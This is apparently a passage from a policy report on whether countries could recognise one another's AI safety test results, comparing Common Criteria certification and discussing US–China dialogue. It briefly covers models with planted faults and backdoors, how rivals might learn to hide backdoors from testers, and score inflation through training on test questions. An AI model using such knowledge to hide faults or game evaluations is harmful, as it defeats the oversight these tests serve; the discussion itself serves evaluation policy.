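A country can use a foreign test as evidence about a particular version of a model, and many countries will have little choice but to do so. But governments have no international agreement to accept one another's AI safety tests, as they do for many other products. Allies could probably reach one for simple tests. The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and may exchange testing methods, but they haven't announced any agreement to test models together or accept each other's results.

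### How recognition works for other products

Mutual recognition saves a manufacturer from paying for the same test in every country where it sells. It usually has four parts:

- **A shared standard** sets out what to test, how to test it and what counts as a pass.
- **Accreditation** shows that a laboratory is competent. An outside body inspects its staff, equipment and methods, usually against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025.
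- **Comparison rounds** check the laboratories' results on the same item, like the proficiency tests that medical laboratories take.
- **An agreement** commits governments to accept certificates from one another's laboratories.

Organisers of comparison rounds often score each laboratory with this formula:

z = (x − X) / σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the accepted value and σ is the spread the organiser considers normal. A score between −2 and 2 is acceptable, and a score below −3 or above 3 means something has probably gone wrong. Suppose the Network had run its 2024 pilot this way, with 96% as the accepted score on the maths problems and a normal spread of 1.5 points. Singapore's first result, 89.9%, would have scored −4.1, and its corrected result, 96.2%, 0.1.

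The accepted value is harder to find for AI. An organiser who adds lead to a water sample knows how much they added, but nobody knows a model's true hacking ability. If none of the institutes tries hard enough to get the model to show that ability, they could all agree on a figure that is too low.

### The Common Criteria and the limit at level 2

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of computer products. Suppose a German company wants to sell a firewall to governments. The company specifies the exact version and the protection it provides. A licensed laboratory tests those claims by a published method, and Germany's certification body reviews the work and issues a certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), a Japanese ministry can accept that certificate without repeating the tests. CCRA members periodically inspect one another's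 certification bodies.

Some CCRA members accept certificates but don't issue them. Cyprus joined on those terms in August 2025, according to the CCRA's *News and Events*. The labour ministry's country would probably want the same role in an arrangement for AI.

The standard's seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs) describe how deeply evaluators examined a product. At EAL2 they test the product, study an outline of its design and search for fairly basic weaknesses. At EAL4 they also examine source code, and at EAL7 they check a formal, mathematical description of the design. According to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a summary by Germany's cybersecurity agency, certificates have generally been recognized only up to EAL2 since 2014. Recognition can extend to higher levels if the certificate follows a collaborative protection profile,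 a detailed set of requirements that members, manufacturers and laboratories write together for one type of product.

The CCRA's *Vision Statement* (2012) gives the reason for the EAL2 limit on products without a shared profile only indirectly. Members wanted results that were "repeatable, comparable, effective", and expected shared profiles to help produce them. The likely reasoning is that deeper evaluations leave more to the evaluators' judgement, so without a profile to limit that judgement, two laboratories could award EAL4 for rather different work. All the members supported profiles, but two objected to the limit.

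A smaller group of European governments, including Finland, Norway and Spain, went further. Under the SOG-IS agreement (2010), they accepted certificates up to EAL4, and higher ones for a few specialised products such as smart cards.

Even within these limits, an earlier text of the CCRA allows participants to decline a certificate in a particular case when national law or an official obligation requires it. Using the standard doesn't automatically bring recognition either. China has adopted the Common Criteria as a national standard but isn't a member of the arrangement.

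If AI followed the same pattern, governments would start by recognising automated benchmarks with fixed questions and published settings. They would be slowest to recognise red teaming and tests of dangerous abilities, which depend most on the tester's skill. Unfortunately, these are the tests for which a small country most needs foreign help, whereas it can run many of the benchmarks itself.

### What AI testing lacks

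AI has no stable standard to put in a certificate. The Network's joint guidance explains how to run and report a benchmark, but it doesn't define a pass, and a pass mark could become useless once models improve. Governments also use the same words differently. Kimmel warns in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that "secure and controllable" can mean protecting users or protecting a country's own technology from foreigners. American and Chinese experts have written a joint glossary of AI terms in national security, last updated in January 2026. According to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, it lists each side's definitions separately, without trying to merge them. This helps the two sides discuss AI, but a shared test needs a single definition.

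There is also no established international accreditation for laboratories that test advanced models for severe risks. Companies can get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, but it covers how they manage AI, not how a particular model behaves. An accreditation body would need both people who can judge a hacking test and the authority to reject a laboratory. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that this combination is rare in both the United States and China, because the people who know most about testing models often have no authority and the officials in charge lack their expertise.

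Another problem is that the developer of a hosted model can change its weights, instructions or filters overnight, whereas a Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a firewall. The labour ministry would have no easy way to tell whether the American model it was considering was still the one that a foreign institute had tested.

It is easier to check that an open-weight model is the same one that was tested. The ministry's engineers can run the downloaded file through a standard formula that produces a short fingerprint, then compare it with the fingerprint in the test report. If even one number in the weights has changed, the fingerprints will almost certainly differ. The ministry would still have to test its own search tool and filters.

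Even a model that doesn't change may be out of date before anyone can certify it. Common Criteria evaluations often take many months. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 only 59 days after GLM-5.2, so a certificate for GLM-5.2 that took six months would have arrived long after most buyers had switched to a newer model.

### Secret tasks and foreign checks

Publishing a firewall test does much less harm than publishing an AI test. If a manufacturer reads the requirements in advance and builds a firewall that meets them, buyers get what they wanted. But a developer that trains a model on published questions may raise the model's score without otherwise improving it. Testers therefore keep their best questions secret, which means people in other countries can't check them.

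Foreign checks are worth having because ordinary mistakes can ruin a test. A foreign government that received only a final score from the Network's agent exercise would not have known about the wrong file name.

Testers can ease this conflict by showing an outsider a random sample. Suppose a foreign reviewer reads 60 of an institute's 500 secret tasks and finds no faults. If 5% of the tasks were faulty, there would be less than a 5% chance that the sample included none of them. The institute could then retire those 60 tasks and keep the other 440 secret. It could also publish a fingerprint of the whole set before testing a model, to prove later to a reviewer that it hadn't swapped any tasks after seeing the results.

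Sampling doesn't work as well for tests on chemical or biological weapons, because a single task and its marking guide may contain dangerous information. Close allies could let people with security clearances read such tasks in a secure room. A rival is unlikely to do this, since the tasks would also reveal which weapons it worries about and how much its scientists know.

### What allies and China have started

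Allied institutes have tested models together several times, including the British and American test of Kimi K3. Joint tests are good preparation for recognizing each other's results because each team can see how the other works. They don't yet save much effort, though, because both teams still take part, whereas recognition would let one country use the other's results without joining the test.

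The EU has gone furthest in writing conditions for outside testers. Its code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators test models that could pose severe risks. The evaluators must have:

- expertise in the risk, and experience of testing models
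- adequate information security
- an agreement to protect the developer's confidential information.

The code lets a developer skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already passed its assessment. The second is when the developer has searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found no qualified evaluator. In that case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is realistic while good evaluators are scarce, but it could also reward a developer for a half-hearted search.

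These conditions describe a qualified evaluator but fall short of accreditation, because the developer decides who qualifies. The code also doesn't oblige any other government to accept the result. For high-risk systems that need an outside assessment, such as some facial recognition systems, the AI Act allows foreign bodies to do the assessment if their country has an agreement with the EU. A similar rule for advanced general-purpose models would be a natural next step.

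On 31 March 2026, Zhou Bowen, who chairs China's new standards group on AI safety, proposed exploring international recognition of evaluation results. The group's parent body published its priorities four days later. According to Concordia AI, they include the safety of AI agents and the grading of AI applications by risk, but not recognition. Zhou's invitation therefore seems sincere, but there does not yet seem to be a plan to carry it out.

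Other Chinese proposals are more modest. According to *AI Safety in China*, Cai Cuihong, of the Fudan-hosted centre that published a national AI index, proposed in May that China and the United States exchange evaluation and red-teaming methods on equal terms. The World Internet Conference has suggested shared evaluation tools and testing platforms as part of an international warning system, according to *AI Safety in China #24*.

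Foreign governments may object that Chinese testing is too close to the security services. One vice-chair of Zhou's group comes from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which Western researchers have linked to the Ministry of State Security. But intelligence agencies test products in the West too. The US National Security Agency oversees the American Common Criteria scheme, and allies accept its certificates because they trust the United States.

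### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start talks on AI. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the summit produced no joint statement on AI and no specific project. In September, they formally set up a regular dialogue and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House didn't define "incident".

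The United States and China haven't even agreed on a name for their AI dialogue. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue" in an otherwise very similar statement, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

The clearest official reference to testing came on 10 November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The leaders met in Shenzhen about a week later. Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Afterwards,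 Bessent stressed their agreement that humans should be involved in military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The reported achievements didn't include testing, so the exchange of testing practices was still an expectation.

There is no public sign that members of China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization have adopted a common test or promised to accept one another's results. The organization could still influence testing through its training courses, because officials who learn to use Chinese benchmarks there may keep using them at home.

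Previous talks give some reason for caution. At a 2024 meeting in Geneva, the US sent technical experts while China sent mainly political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade, according to MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked seven former US officials and six participants in unofficial talks to rate twelve possible topics. The former officials gave only two a better than even chance of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly everything. Ratings from thirteen people, drawn partly from one diplomat's contacts, are weak evidence about the odds, but the difference between the groups is notable because the former officials had negotiated with China.

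### Options for countries that don't trust each other

Rival countries have a practical reason to care about each other's tests. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued before the May summit that people could misuse a dangerous model anywhere, whether its developer was in San Francisco or Shenzhen. Rivals can cooperate in at least four ways without fully recognizing each other's tests.

| Option | What it could prove | What it would expose | Who is likely to object |
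|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange methods but no results | Nothing about any particular model | Which risks each side looks for, and how | Opponents of cooperation with China |
| Test the same open-weight models separately and publish the settings | Whether results can be repeated | Prompts, software and any public tasks | Developers whose models do badly |
| Test shared reference models with known faults | Whether each side's testers can find the faults | Gaps in each side's skills | Security agencies |
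| Use a third-country tester, such as Singapore | What a tester outside both countries found | Secret tasks and perhaps unreleased models | Developers and both governments |

Exchanging testing methods is the most likely form of cooperation. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that each side share its testing protocols and safeguards, then decide for itself what to adopt. Neither side would have to make a concession, so there would be no deal to cheat on. The main risk is that a good method for drawing out a model's hacking ability also helps people who want to use that ability. Both sides would probably keep their best techniques to themselves.

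In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire expects Beijing not to negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and wants a narrow dialogue combined with pressure through export controls. His expectation is a stronger reason to avoid relying on Chinese promises than to avoid comparing methods. Former officials cited by Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, argue that talks would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing could reasonably expect the same benefit, which might make both sides more willing to attend but also more guarded. According to Stan, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios supports dialogue but says it must not drift towards global governance.

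Outsiders would learn more if two countries tested the same open-weight model separately, which they could do without an agreement. The American centre has already published many of its settings for GLM-5.2. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has used the same free British testing software, could repeat the public benchmarks with the same version, tools and token limits. If a laboratory in each country got nearly the same result, a buyer elsewhere would have good reason to believe it.

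The testers should decide in advance what "nearly the same" means. If each draws its own random sample of 500 tasks and the model solves about 80% of them, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to five percentage points. They should also include American models such as gpt-oss, or Chinese developers could fairly complain that only their models were being examined. This option's main weakness is that it leaves out the leading closed models, including the ministry's American candidate.

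Two countries could use shared reference models to check how well their laboratories find faults. Each country could build several models with planted faults, seal the list of faults, and give copies of the models to both sides. A laboratory that found eight out of ten faults would have done well, but with so few faults, its true detection rate for similar ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

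A good result would also prove only that a laboratory is competent. It could still choose not to report a hidden fault in its own country's models. Security agencies would also object, because a rival that learned which faults went unnoticed would know how to hide one. The organisers could lower this risk by using ordinary faults, such as leaking personal data, instead of deliberate backdoors, but the exercise would then be a weaker test of finding backdoors, which is the hardest problem.

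Singapore is probably the most plausible third-country tester. It has its own AI safety institute, helped lead the Network's multilingual exercise, and has issued Common Criteria certificates since 2019. But China may see a member of the Network as too close to the United States, and American companies may not be free to cooperate. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models. By mid-July it had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the stronger Mythos 5 to approved American users, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Even Britain briefly lost early access to new American models in September, so Singapore could hardly count on getting it.

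Singapore's testers could do a lot without early access. They can download the Chinese model that the labour ministry is considering, buy access to the American one, and run the same tests on both, covering hijacking, jailbreaks and responses to harmless requests. Their report could help the ministry even if neither the American nor the Chinese government recognised it, as long as it identified the exact versions tested and included enough of the method for the four engineers to repeat a sample of the tests in their own language.
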